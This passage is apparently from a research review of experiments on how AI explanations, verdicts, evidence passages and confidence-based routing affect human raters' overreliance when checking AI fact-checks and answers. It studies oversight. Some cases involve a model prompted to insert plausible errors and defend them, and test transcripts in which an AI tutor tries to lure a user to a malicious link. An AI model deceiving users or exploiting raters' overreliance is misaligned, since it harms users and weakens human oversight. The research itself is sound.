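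Later work on debate between AI systems gives more support for presenting opposing arguments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compares debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. Both human and AI judges were more accurate with debate, and the humans reached 70.1%. But outperforming a single adviser is easier than outperforming the source text, and Si and colleagues' contrastive display did not outperform the source text.

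### Explanations in place of the source

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a more pronounced form of the same danger in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, which reports a larger experiment with a newer model. They asked 162 people to check details that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. For each article, participants judged five answers, such as the study's location or main finding. About 30% of the answers were wrong because the researchers had told the model to produce some plausible errors.

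One group could open the full article. A second saw the three paragraphs that shared the most important words with the answer, and a third saw only an explanation by gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. Average accuracy was 85.7% with the article, 83.1% with the paragraphs and 80.8% with the explanation. These differences were not significant, but the groups differed clearly in how often they accepted the AI's answers.

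That makes it possible to estimate the split. Let $x$ be the share of right answers that people accepted and $y$ the share of wrong answers that they rejected. With 30% of the answers wrong,

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.7x + 0.3y, \qquad \text{acceptance} = 0.7x + 0.3(1-y).$$

Subtracting one from the other gives $y = (\text{accuracy} - \text{acceptance} + 0.3)/0.6$, and $x$ follows.

| Display | Seconds per answer | Answers accepted | Right answers accepted (estimate) | Wrong answers rejected (estimate) |
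|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 91% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | 84% | 81% |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 98% | 41% |

People with the explanation accepted nearly everything, so they missed more than half of the errors. Irons and colleagues confirm that this group did significantly worse on the wrong answers than either of the other groups. On these estimates, replacing the paragraphs with the explanation would raise accuracy only if the AI's answers were right more than about 74% of the time. In Si and colleagues' study, the threshold is about 70%.

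The experiment probably overstates the harm an honest AI checker would do. The researchers prompted the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate" whether the answer was right or wrong, and although it sometimes objected, it mostly had to defend what it was given. Participants had read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so they were trusting an independent check that never took place. They also had no source text to consult.

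Even so, the trust ratings suggest that such explanations work on people by raising their trust in the AI that produced the answers. The group with explanations rated their trust in the AI at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, against 4.1 for the group with the article and 4.3 for the group with the paragraphs. This group did not rate the explanations as more trustworthy than the other groups rated the article or the paragraphs, so asking raters only whether they trusted the explanation would have missed the effect.

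### When raters have both the explanation and the evidence

The results look different in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 208 participants each assessed eight claims from professional fact-checking sites with the help of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open-weight model. Everyone saw the AI verdict, a certainty percentage and two evidence documents, which they could open with a click. They had up to five minutes per claim.

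The groups differed only in the explanation they saw. One group saw reasons for the verdict, and another saw reasons for the model's certainty, such as two conflicting passages. The control group saw a sentence that only restated the verdict and the percentage.

One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The AI judged this "false" with 31% certainty. Its explanation quoted a line from the evidence saying that a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less, so anyone who read the explanation had, in effect, already seen the most useful part of the evidence.

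The AI was right on four of the eight claims. Participants went along with it as follows.

| Display | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The explanations made no significant difference to how often people accepted advice, right or wrong, but they made people much less likely to open all the evidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that the explanation, perhaps with one document, was often enough for a decision. In that case, it would be sensible to leave the other documents unopened. It could also be that people checked less without making more mistakes on these claims because only four of them came with wrong advice.

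Participants also had far less to search through than Si and colleagues' workers. Two documents in five minutes is manageable, and the explanations pointed to particular lines in them, so a rater who doubted an explanation could check it quickly. Finding the same line among ten passages, most of them collapsed, would take longer and might not seem worth it. Warren and colleagues warn that people may be worse at spotting misleading explanations when the evidence is longer or more complex.

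But the amount of evidence cannot easily explain the whole difference. The groups that opened less of it did not, on average, accept more wrong advice, as they should have if people resisted that advice because they read everything. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the explanation also did not cut reading short, since workers with both the passages and the explanation took slightly longer than workers with the passages alone.

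The changed question is a more likely explanation. In three trial sessions, Warren and colleagues first asked people whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit, and people often concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then asked participants to choose between "use AI prediction" and "do more research", told them to imagine that they were about to publish the assessment, and added the time limit. This shifted attention to whether the AI deserved trust, which is a good focus for catching its errors.

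It also let participants who had no idea whether a claim was true choose "do more research", which counted as resisting bad advice if the AI was wrong. In Si and colleagues' study, the same people would have had to guess, and would have been wrong about half the time. Low acceptance of wrong advice is therefore a weaker achievement than a correct verdict. This caution also led people to turn down correct advice more than a quarter of the time.

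A third difference may matter more than either of these. Si and colleagues added a verdict and the reasons for it together, while Warren and colleagues added only the reasons, since their control group already saw the verdict. If the verdict is the main influence on raters, the two results are compatible, because raters who can already see "false" on the screen would not be much more likely to accept it when the AI adds a paragraph about why. Jain and colleagues' experiment is a better test of this, since one of its displays contained evidence without an AI verdict.

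Chance could also explain part of the gap. In Warren and colleagues' study, participants accepted wrong advice four points more often when they saw reasons for the verdict, the type of explanation closest to ChatGPT's. The 95% range, which treats every decision as independent, runs from a fall of about four points to a rise of about twelve. Si and colleagues found that adding the explanation to the passages raised the share of misled workers by 11 points, just inside that range. Warren and colleagues found no sign of added overreliance, but their study was not precise enough to rule out an effect that large.

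For a developer, the practical difference between these experiments is whether raters can still consult the source. Raters did worst when explanations replaced the evidence, in Irons and colleagues' study and in Si and colleagues' explanation-only group. When raters had both the explanation and the evidence, the drop in accuracy was smaller or too small to detect.

### AI fact-checks of political headlines

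An experiment on headlines has a much larger sample and shows what happens when the AI is often unsure. Its participants were social media users rather than raters, and believing a headline is not quite the same as giving a verdict on it. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. About half of the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it.

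One group of participants had no help, another saw a fact-check by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) under every headline, a third could click to reveal it, and a fourth saw fact-checks written by people. The main measure was discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false headlines they believe. Someone who believes 60% of the true headlines and 25% of the false ones has a discernment of 35 points.

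Compulsory ChatGPT fact-checks changed discernment by −4.5 points, with a 95% range from −10.0 to +0.9, so there was no clear effect. Optional ChatGPT fact-checks changed it by −0.3 points. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 points.

ChatGPT correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines but only three of the 20 true ones. It called four of the true headlines false and was unsure about the other 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyzes the data and puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52%, counting "unsure" as a mistake. Showing people the output of an AI with that record is unlikely to help them much unless their own accuracy barely drops when the AI is wrong or unsure.

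Belief in true headlines fell by 12.8 points when ChatGPT had called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9.1 points when it was unsure about them. The second figure comes from only two headlines, so it may reflect something particular to them. Still, it is a reason not to assume that an AI does no harm by admitting uncertainty. A reader who expects the AI to clearly label false headlines as false may take "I don't have any information on this" as a mild endorsement.

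For headlines that ChatGPT judged correctly, DeVerna and colleagues found no significant change in belief. Perhaps people already disbelieved many of the false ones. In the break-even formula, $G$ was close to zero, so nothing offset the losses.

The comparison with human fact-checks is not entirely fair, because those fact-checks were always correct, opened with a plain statement that the claim was true or false, and included a comment on the publisher's reputation. The researchers also collected that group's data in 2024, a year after the rest. The 18-point gain shows that short, accurate and definite fact-checks can help, whoever writes them, but not that people benefit less from the same text when an AI has written it.

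People who chose to open the optional fact-checks were 29 points more likely to believe false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly labelled than people who left them closed. Participants decided which fact-checks to open, and they may have looked mainly at those for headlines they already found believable, so the difference doesn't show that reading a correct fact-check made people more likely to believe false headlines. It does suggest that many of them read the correction and kept their opinion.

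In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), people could ask as many questions as they liked of chatbots set up for fact-checking with live web access. Unlike ChatGPT in the earlier experiment, these chatbots helped people tell true headlines from false ones, though wrong AI verdicts still influenced what people believed. The researchers suspect that the improvement came from web search, live conversation in place of screenshots, and headlines less than six months old. All three changed together, so the study can't show which of them mattered.

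The break-even formula predicts roughly this for better models, even if each mistake is as persuasive as before. But under confidence-based routing, people see only the items the AI is unsure about, and a 2026 model may be right about those no more often than GPT-3.5 was about the claims Si and colleagues tested.

### More passages or fewer

None of these experiments shows how many passages a rater should see. No published fact-checking experiment seems to vary only the number of passages. Trials that replace full pages with summaries come close, but they change who wrote the text as well as its length.

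The closest comparison is between Irons and colleagues' full articles and their sets of three paragraphs, because the words in both came from the same source. People took about 13 seconds longer per answer with the full article and found it harder to use, but they were no less accurate. They were somewhat more accurate with the full text on answers that summarized several parts of the article, though the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons ($p = 0.08$). If anything, this is evidence against overload, but it is only weak evidence about search results, because an article has an order and a single subject, and a reader can search it for a word.

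By the estimates above, people who saw three paragraphs caught more of the wrong answers than people who saw the article, but they also rejected more of the right ones. Irons and colleagues suggest that people leaned towards rejecting an answer when they could not confirm it from the excerpt. That makes sense if, for example, someone is checking a list of four threats to an animal and the paragraphs mention only two. Irons and colleagues also cite a study by Butcher and colleagues (2024), in which people who worked from retrieved passages were faster than people who searched full texts but missed more of the key information.

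*What Else Do I Need to Know?* (2023) examines question-answering systems that show users too little context to judge an answer. In one example, users needed to know that the actress Alicia Vikander is Swedish, but the displayed text did not include this. When the researchers added a passage with the missing background, people became significantly better at spotting wrong answers. Highlighting parts of the text did not further reduce overreliance on the systems.

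In that experiment, the extra text supplied what the user lacked. Si and colleagues' results, split by search quality, are consistent with this, since workers did worse when the ten passages lacked a necessary sentence. Neither result shows what happens when someone adds seven loosely related paragraphs to a list that is already complete, which is where overload should appear if it exists.

A direct test would not be especially difficult. If every list contained the decisive passage and raters varied as much as Si and colleagues' workers did, about 90 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between raters shown three passages and raters shown ten. The display would need to show every passage in full, or at least record which ones raters expanded, because raters given ten might read only the first three.

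## Experiments that show raters more or less of an AI assistant's work

Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an AI assistant's output mislead raters by showing different parts to different people, using nine displays. Raters who saw search results and evidence passages but none of the assistant's conclusions did best overall. Those who also saw its explanations and verdicts did better than this group when the AI was right, but so much worse when it was wrong that on average they did not clearly beat people working alone.

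### Sending only the uncertain sentences to people

The assistant fact-checked 87.7% of the full collection of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters working without help, who were recruited from the crowdwork site Prolific. People rarely add much to an AI that already outperforms them, so the researchers looked for sentences that people judged more accurately than the assistant did.

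The researchers used the assistant's confidence score, which measures how far its 50 runs on a sentence agree. The runs can use different searches and reach different verdicts. Because there are only two possible verdicts, the score can't fall below 50%. The score predicted accuracy fairly well. The AI was more accurate than every group of raters when nearly all its runs agreed, but people were more accurate when the runs were split.

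Jain and colleagues set the confidence cut-off at 62%. A sentence scored at or below this when no more than about 20 of its 33 or so usable runs agreed. The AI was right on only about 60% of these 280 sentences, which made up 15% of the collection. Confidence-based routing sends them to people and leaves the other 1,638 to the AI.

Judging from the published figures, the AI was right on about 92% of the sentences it kept. The remaining mistakes, which no person sees, number roughly 125, compared with about 110 among the 280 sentences that go to people. Flawless raters would therefore raise the whole system's accuracy to only about 93.5%. The researchers also chose the cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the results, so it may work less well on new ones.

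### Ten groups of raters

The researchers put each rater in one of ten groups. One group had no assistance, and the other nine each saw a different display. The groups averaged 72 people, who gave about 36 verdicts each.

For each sentence, the researchers considered only the assistant's runs that had reached the majority verdict and displayed the one that scored highest with a reward model. They had trained this model to predict which outputs human fact-checkers prefer. When the AI verdict was wrong, this method may have selected an unusually convincing argument for it.

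One group saw only the search results, and another saw them with the selected evidence passages. Six groups saw combinations of the explanations, the AI verdicts and the confidence score, from the overall AI verdict alone to the full output. The last group saw a debate display, with one output for each verdict.

The table shows the share of correct verdicts on the 280 sentences for the displays with the most complete figures. Entries marked "about" are estimates based on the published averages and regression coefficients.

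| Display | All 280 | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | about 71% | about 65% |
| Search results and evidence passages | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with explanations and AI verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| The same, with the confidence score as well | about 69% | 84% | about 46% |
| Debate | 64.9% | about 69% | about 58% |

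Jain and colleagues report a baseline of 67.3% in their statistical tests but 69.3% in a chart caption. Only the lower figure is consistent with the split between sentences the AI got right and those it got wrong, so the evidence passages probably added six points rather than four.

That gain was the only significant improvement over the baseline ($p = 0.023$), but the researchers compared nine displays with the same baseline and report no correction for multiple comparisons. If no display had any effect, and if we assume for simplicity that the comparisons are independent, at least one would still produce a result this strong almost a fifth of the time. The evidence display was significantly better than the debate display ($p = 0.003$) and a display with only the overall AI verdict and the confidence score ($p = 0.043$), but it was not significantly better than the one that added explanations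 and AI verdicts.

Most of these comparisons reveal little about evidence overload because the displays differ in kind as well as length. The exception is the comparison between search results alone and search results with evidence passages. The passages are quotations from those results, so adding them put more text on the screen but almost no new information. Accuracy rose from 68.7% to 73.3%. The increase could be due to chance, but overload would be expected to lower accuracy.

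A likely reason is that the selection meant raters did not have to sift through the results. Raters who saw only search results took longer per sentence than any other group. Jain and colleagues suspect that these raters had the most to read and read it carefully. If so, the selected quotations worked like the ranked list in the reading model, where the decisive passage comes near the top.

### Why the fullest displays both helped and hurt most

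There were only two possible verdicts, so when a rater and the AI were both wrong, they had nearly always given the same verdict. The split scores therefore also measure how often raters agreed with the AI. Without help, raters gave the AI's verdict 71% of the time when it was right and about 38% of the time when it was wrong. When raters could see the explanations and the AI's verdicts, these figures rose to 86% and about 55%.

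The explanations and AI verdicts raised raters' agreement with the AI by about 15 points where it was right and 16 or 17 where it was wrong, so they made people more willing to agree but no better at telling when they should. The evidence passages instead raised agreement by eight points where the AI was right and lowered it by two or three where it was wrong.

The harm from the fuller displays is much better established than the average benefit of the evidence passages. On sentences the AI got wrong, raters who saw the explanations and AI verdicts, with or without the confidence score, were significantly less accurate than the baseline ($p < 0.001$). They had been told in a tutorial to be critical, and each AI verdict was labeled as possibly incorrect.

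The confidence score did not prevent overreliance either. On these 280 sentences the score was never above 62%, and the display described scores in that range as "low". Seeing "inaccurate" next to "low" confidence gave raters good reason to check the evidence, but showing them only the overall AI verdict and the confidence score, with no explanation, still produced significant overreliance ($p = 0.042$).

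The AI verdict alone did not significantly lower accuracy on these sentences. By the regression estimates, it lowered accuracy by about eight points at most, half as much as the AI verdicts and explanations together. This suggests that raters who can already see the AI verdict are easier to mislead when they also read the reasons for it. Warren and colleagues found little effect from adding such reasons, but their participants did not have to reach a verdict.

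The break-even formula shows when explanations and AI verdicts are worth adding to the evidence passages. They gained about 7 points where the AI was right and lost about 19 where it was wrong, so they pay only if the AI is right on more than

$$\frac{19}{7+19} \approx 73\%$$

of the sentences. It was right on about 60% of the sentences that went to people, but on 87.7% of the whole collection. If the gains and losses stayed the same, the fuller display would be the better choice for raters who check everything and the worse one for raters who see only what the AI is unsure about. Jain and colleagues draw a similar lesson and advise developers not to test a display separately from the routing that decides which items reach it.

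### What the split leaves out

Only the evidence display both helped raters when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. But "right" and "wrong" here describe the AI's final verdict, which can be wrong even when its quotations are sound. Suppose the AI quotes a page with the correct date of a battle, but misreads it and calls an accurate sentence inaccurate. A rater who sees only the quotation benefits from the search without seeing the mistake. If the AI had quoted an unreliable page instead, hiding its reasoning would not have helped.

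The result therefore supports hiding the AI's conclusions when it has searched well but reasoned badly. It does not show that raters stay accurate when the evidence is bad. To test that, researchers would have to grade the quotations separately and compare raters' accuracy on sentences with sound quotations and sentences with misleading ones.

The estimate is also imprecise. Raters with evidence passages scored 2.5 points above the baseline on the sentences the AI got wrong, but a rough 95% range runs from a loss of about six points to a gain of about ten. The experiment could therefore have missed a modest amount of overreliance.

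Raters did have one defence against poor evidence, since they could follow a link from each quotation to its source. People seem to want information about sources. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which includes the experiment by Warren and colleagues as a chapter, reports that participants tried to work out how reliable the sources were even though the display deliberately left out the sources' names.

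### Two outputs that argue for opposite verdicts

The debate display showed two complete outputs, except for the confidence score. The researchers used the best-scoring run for each verdict and had not trained the assistant to argue for an assigned side. They could do this because the runs on these sentences were often almost evenly split between the verdicts.

Raters who saw the debate display did not overrely on the AI, but they did not benefit from the display. They averaged 64.9%, the lowest of the ten groups, although not significantly below the baseline. Si and colleagues' contrastive explanation also limited the harm from wrong AI answers, but it removed much of the benefit of right ones.

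Accuracy with the debate display was two or three points below the baseline, both where the AI was right and where it was wrong. This fits Jain and colleagues' suspicion of evidence overload, since the debate display had twice as much text as the next longest display. However, both drops are small enough to be due to chance. Raters who ignored the display should have scored the same as people without it, apart from any effect of losing time or patience while scrolling past it.

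The two sides' arguments may also have cancelled each other out. A rater who reads a good case for each verdict and can't tell which is better is no better at picking the right verdict, regardless of the arguments' length. A debate between two three-line arguments would show whether length was the problem.

### Time and money

Every kind of assistance made raters slower. Across the ten groups, they gave an average of 14.2 verdicts per paid hour, or about one every four minutes. Raters took a good deal longer with evidence passages than with no help, perhaps because they followed the links and read the pages. The confidence score, which is only a number and a label, also seemed to slow them down, especially next to a full explanation.

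Si and colleagues, by contrast, found that an AI explanation cuts the time per claim. Their workers read the explanation instead of ten paragraphs, while these raters could search the open web with or without the assistant, so its output didn't necessarily replace any searching. The six-point gain from evidence passages therefore took extra time, and raters without assistance would have produced more verdicts in the same paid hours.

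The researchers also offered three further groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they gave at least six verdicts and got 80% of them right. The bonus made people slower but did not significantly raise their average accuracy with any display. On the sentences the AI got wrong, unassisted raters with a bonus were more accurate than those without one (67.1% compared with 61.4%, $p = 0.049$), so extra effort may help on hard items.

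But the bonus did not reduce overreliance. Raters who saw explanations and AI verdicts still did far worse on those sentences than unassisted raters with the same bonus ($p < 0.001$). By contrast, Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that people rely less on wrong AI advice when they are paid for performance. Perhaps these raters already believed that following the AI verdict gave them the best chance of earning the bonus. Among raters with a bonus, the evidence passages added only 3.5 points, which was not significant ($p = 0.348$). The effect in this near-repetition is therefore in the same direction as the main result but does not confirm it.

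### From 87.7% to 91.3%

A developer would normally collect several verdicts per sentence and use the majority, but the ten-group experiment had too few verdicts for that. Jain and colleagues therefore tested the evidence display again with 264 people, who gave about six verdicts per sentence. On the 280 uncertain sentences, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and the majority verdict was right 84.5% of the time. Combining these majority verdicts with the AI's verdicts on all the other sentences gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

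The whole 3.6-point gain comes from the 280 sentences, which make up 15% of the collection. Accuracy on them rose by about 24 points, from about 60% to 84.5%, which adds about 3.5 points overall. Pooling the verdicts contributed much of the gain, since a single assisted rater per sentence would have brought overall accuracy to just under 90%.

It is harder to say how much the evidence passages contributed. Routing the same sentences to unassisted people had produced 89.3%, two points less, a statistically significant difference. But the unassisted verdicts came from the first wave of the study, while the assisted wave was open to everyone who had taken part before. The researchers acknowledge that some of the difference may be due to experience.

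### When practised raters no longer gained

The final wave makes this explanation more likely. Raters judged the whole collection again under four conditions, with an average of 471 people in each. Many had practised on earlier waves or on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Unassisted raters now scored 74.1% on the 280 uncertain sentences, up from 67.3%. This gain is slightly larger than the one the evidence passages had given less practised raters.

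In this wave, the evidence passages no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw the full output with the confidence score scored 70.0%, four points below those with no help ($p = 0.004$). When the raters' majority vote was combined with the AI's ratings of the other sentences, accuracy was 90.3% with unassisted raters, 90.5% with evidence passages and 88.9% with the full output. All three still beat the AI alone. Routing sentences to unassisted raters raised accuracy by almost three points, and showing raters the evidence passages added a further 0.2.

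Raters with the full output scored about 69% in the earlier wave and 70.0% in this one, while unassisted raters improved by almost seven points. Raters who saw the AI's conclusions seemed unable to use what they had learned. This would make sense if seeing the output moves all raters towards the AI's answer. Adopting the verdict of an AI that is right 60% of the time would lower accuracy much more for a rater who would be right 74% of the time alone than for a weak rater.

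Practice may not be the only cause. The researchers compared the pool's average at different times, and less careful raters may have dropped out in between. People could also join more than one condition, so some of the "unassisted" raters had probably used the assistant before and may have learned from it how to search. If so, the evidence display might have trained raters even though it no longer helped those who were using it. Whatever the cause, a developer who tests a display on new recruits can't assume it will still help the same people months later.

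### Two candidate answers

Jain also directed *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), which tried similar methods on a much wider range of tasks. Its 1,886 questions came from nine datasets and include logic puzzles, graduate-level science questions, factual questions that need several searches, and questions about long stories or about transcripts in which an AI assistant may be pursuing a hidden aim. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and the participants were again Prolific workers.

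Confidence-based routing barely improved accuracy. The researchers tested it on 952 questions, after setting aside one dataset on which the AI was almost perfect. GPT-5-mini got 68.9% right, the majority answer of unassisted people was right on 49.9%, and the best routing method got 69.3%, about four more questions than the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the confidence score was poor at identifying them. On the transcripts with possible deception, the score was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

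The questions on which the AI's confidence was lowest were also hard for people. On 122 of them, individual participants without an AI display were right 28.4% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the AI. In the fact-checking study, by contrast, unassisted raters were more accurate than the AI on sentences where its confidence was low.

Xu and colleagues tested two kinds of assistance on these 122 questions. In the first, participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose to 38.3%, just above the AI's. In the second, the AI split each question into parts and asked participants for help with the parts it was unsure about. The table divides the results by whether the AI's own final answer was right.

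| Assistance | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two candidate answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Question split into parts | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing the two candidate answers raised participants' accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly ($p = 0.006$) and by a nonsignificant 5.3 points on questions it had answered incorrectly ($p = 0.213$). Weighted by the number of questions, about two thirds of the overall gain came from the 46 questions the AI had answered correctly, so participants improved mostly by adopting right answers rather than by catching wrong ones.

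The evidence for any gain is also thin. It comes from 46 participants, whose majority-vote answers improved only from 43 to 47 correct out of 122. The people without an AI display were not entirely unassisted, because the instructions let them use the web and other AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI alone.

Xu and colleagues describe the pattern as overreliance. Participants adopted 77% of the AI's correct suggestions and 61% of its wrong ones. Their accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong still did not fall below the baseline. Unassisted people got fewer than one in five of those questions right, so a wrong suggestion usually replaced an answer that would have been wrong anyway. In the fact-checking study, raters without help were right on 61.5% of the sentences the AI got wrong, so following the AI on those sentences lowered their accuracy. The same overreliance can therefore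 reduce accuracy on moderately hard questions but not on very hard ones.

Whether a suggestion helped seemed to depend on the question. For questions about a long story, a candidate answer gave people something specific to look for and confirm in the text. Where checking was tedious, as with deeply nested logical expressions, people seemed to take the suggestion as a shortcut, even when a careful person working alone could have found the right answer. They also tended to favour the first suggestion, and on several puzzles and science questions they passed over the second, which was correct.

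### Splitting the question into parts

Splitting a question is meant to limit people's work to the steps the AI can't do. GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine parts and answered all of them. People helped with the parts where its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total. GPT-5-mini then combined the human and AI answers into a final one.

This worked for factual questions that require several linked lookups, such as identifying a politician who took up a post in the same year as another event. On 20 such questions, the majority was right 55% of the time, compared with 45% for unassisted people and 30% for the AI. People could search for each missing fact separately.

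The score on the story questions also rose, from 37.5% for unassisted people to 62.5%, but people contributed almost nothing to the increase. The AI sent them only 0.5% of the parts, and its own score on those questions was also 62.5%.

On the deception transcripts, the method failed on all 17 questions. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini split this case into ten parts about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away, so the raters were never asked whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

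Outside the deception transcripts, the majority answer was correct on 36 of 105 questions when the questions were split into parts, and on 34 without any assistance. But on graduate-level science, splitting the questions reduced the number of correct answers from six out of 12 to one. On some of those questions, GPT-5-mini had answered every part with high confidence and asked for no help, yet its final answer was wrong.

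Xu and colleagues found no sign of overreliance with this method and attribute this to people not seeing the AI's answers. But the interface, as they describe it, showed each part with the AI's proposed answer and a confidence label. People may have been less inclined to copy answers the AI had flagged as doubtful. Or the method may have had too little effect, good or bad, for overreliance to show up in the final answers.

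## Explanations, arguments and visible model workings in other tasks

In most of the fact-checking experiments, raters who saw more text from the AI also saw more of its conclusions, so it is hard to tell whether length or persuasion misled them. Researchers have more control over what they add when they use tasks based on apartment prices, mazes or invented rules. In these tasks, extra material slows people down more consistently than it lowers their accuracy. Giving reasons for an AI's answer tends to make people agree with it whether it is right or wrong, but an explanation can reduce overreliance if it makes a mistake easy to see.

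### Apartment prices with the formula on display

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) made a well-known claim that showing people a model's workings overloads them. In four experiments, they asked 3,800 online workers to estimate what apartments had sold for, with the help of a simple model's prediction. The model added up a fixed value for each feature of an apartment, such as $350,000 for a bathroom.

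Some participants saw this formula, and others saw only the prediction. The formula used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, which included the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two versions of the model gave the same predictions for all but one apartment, so the groups differed almost only in how the model was presented to them.

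The formula doesn't account for how many bathrooms are sensible for an apartment's size. It values a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one. The researchers invented an apartment like this to see who would correct the model's prediction. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who couldn't ($p = 0.003$). The researchers had planned this comparison but had not predicted its direction. In the second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth, they predicted the direction and found the same effect ($p < 0.001$).

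Evidence from a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms is weaker. The planned comparisons showed no significant difference between people who saw the formula and people who didn't in how far they departed from the prediction. In analyses the researchers added afterwards, people who saw the formula made larger errors in estimating the price in both experiments.

On ordinary apartments, people who saw the formula with all eight features, the most information any group received, made larger errors than the other groups with a model in both experiments ($p = 0.007$ and $p < 0.001$). This looks like evidence overload, but the analysis was also unplanned, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mention another possible cause. The eight-feature formula subtracts money for each additional room to correct for overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms. People may have thought this was a mistake and trusted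 the model less.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all the apartments before they heard about the model, and then revised their estimates. This time, people with the formula corrected its mistakes as well as the others did. The researchers suspected that participants in the earlier experiments had been too busy with the numbers to notice the strange layout, and that pricing the apartment first gave people a chance to notice it.

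They tested this idea in a fourth experiment with 800 people. Half saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take this into account. Without the message, people who saw the formula were again worse at correcting the model on both unusual apartments ($p < 0.001$ for each). With the message, the difference was no longer significant ($p = 0.996$ and $p = 0.101$). The researchers had planned all these comparisons.

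The result fits the overload account but doesn't establish it. People learned from the message what they had missed, which would help regardless of why they had missed it. Some may have read the formula easily and accepted $350,000 as the going rate for a bathroom. The fourth experiment used only the two-feature formula, which adds just a few numbers to the screen. The researchers had dropped the eight-feature version because the number of features hadn't strongly affected how well people caught mistakes. If the amount of information were the cause, eight values should have done more harm than two. "Distraction" may describe the result better, because even a short formula can draw attention away from the apartment.

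### Rule lists of different lengths

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) varied the length of explanations directly. Participants checked an imaginary AI that recommended meals or medicines to aliens, so nobody had useful prior knowledge. Each explanation was a list of true rules, two, six or ten lines long. One rule might be that the alien is sad on rainy weekends, and another might give what it eats when sad. Participants had to decide whether the recommendation followed from the rules.

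Each extra line added between 3.3 and 3.8 seconds, so a ten-line list took nearly half a minute longer than a two-line list. Accuracy also fell as the lists grew, clearly for medicines ($p = 0.0001$) and less clearly for meals ($p = 0.004$, which is not significant after correcting for the number of tests).

Narayanan and colleagues say that such changes had little effect on accuracy, but the effect may have been larger than they suggest. If the analysis was a logistic regression, as they describe it, eight extra lines lowered accuracy by only one or two percentage points. An effect that small could hardly have produced such low $p$-values from roughly 1,000 answers per experiment. The published coefficients may instead be changes in the share of correct answers, which would fit the $p$-values. In that case, eight extra lines lowered accuracy by about 9 points for meals and 14 for medicines.

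The same group did not find this effect again, which weakens it as evidence of overload. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) used lists of two, five and ten lines and added two tasks, in which people worked out the recommendation from the rules or said whether a change in the facts would alter the answer. Each extra line now added about a second to the response time, and length had no detectable effect on accuracy ($p = 0.24$ for medicines and $p = 0.84$ for meals). People made many more mistakes on the harder what-if questions than when they worked out a recommendation.

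Both teams told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and set no time limit, so people could take longer over a longer list. They also excluded anyone who failed the practice questions. In the length experiments, Lage and colleagues kept only 128 of their 300 recruits, who were probably more careful than average. Raters with a fixed amount of attention to give have to take the extra reading time from other work. If a rater normally spends a minute on each item, an extra half minute of reading means a third fewer verdicts an hour.

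### Explanations that add no text

Explanations can change people's answers without giving them any more to read. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked 1,626 crowdworkers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. For the reviews, the AI's explanation was coloured highlighting on the words that counted most towards its answer. For the logic questions, it was at most two sentences, written by a person.

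Earlier researchers had reported that explanations improve people's decisions, but they had mostly used AI systems that were much more accurate than their participants. With such systems, anything that makes people agree with the AI raises their score. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose items on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. They also showed a comparison group the AI's answer and its confidence, to measure what the explanation added.

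On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time working alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Adding explanations did not significantly raise accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, so these effects roughly cancelled out.

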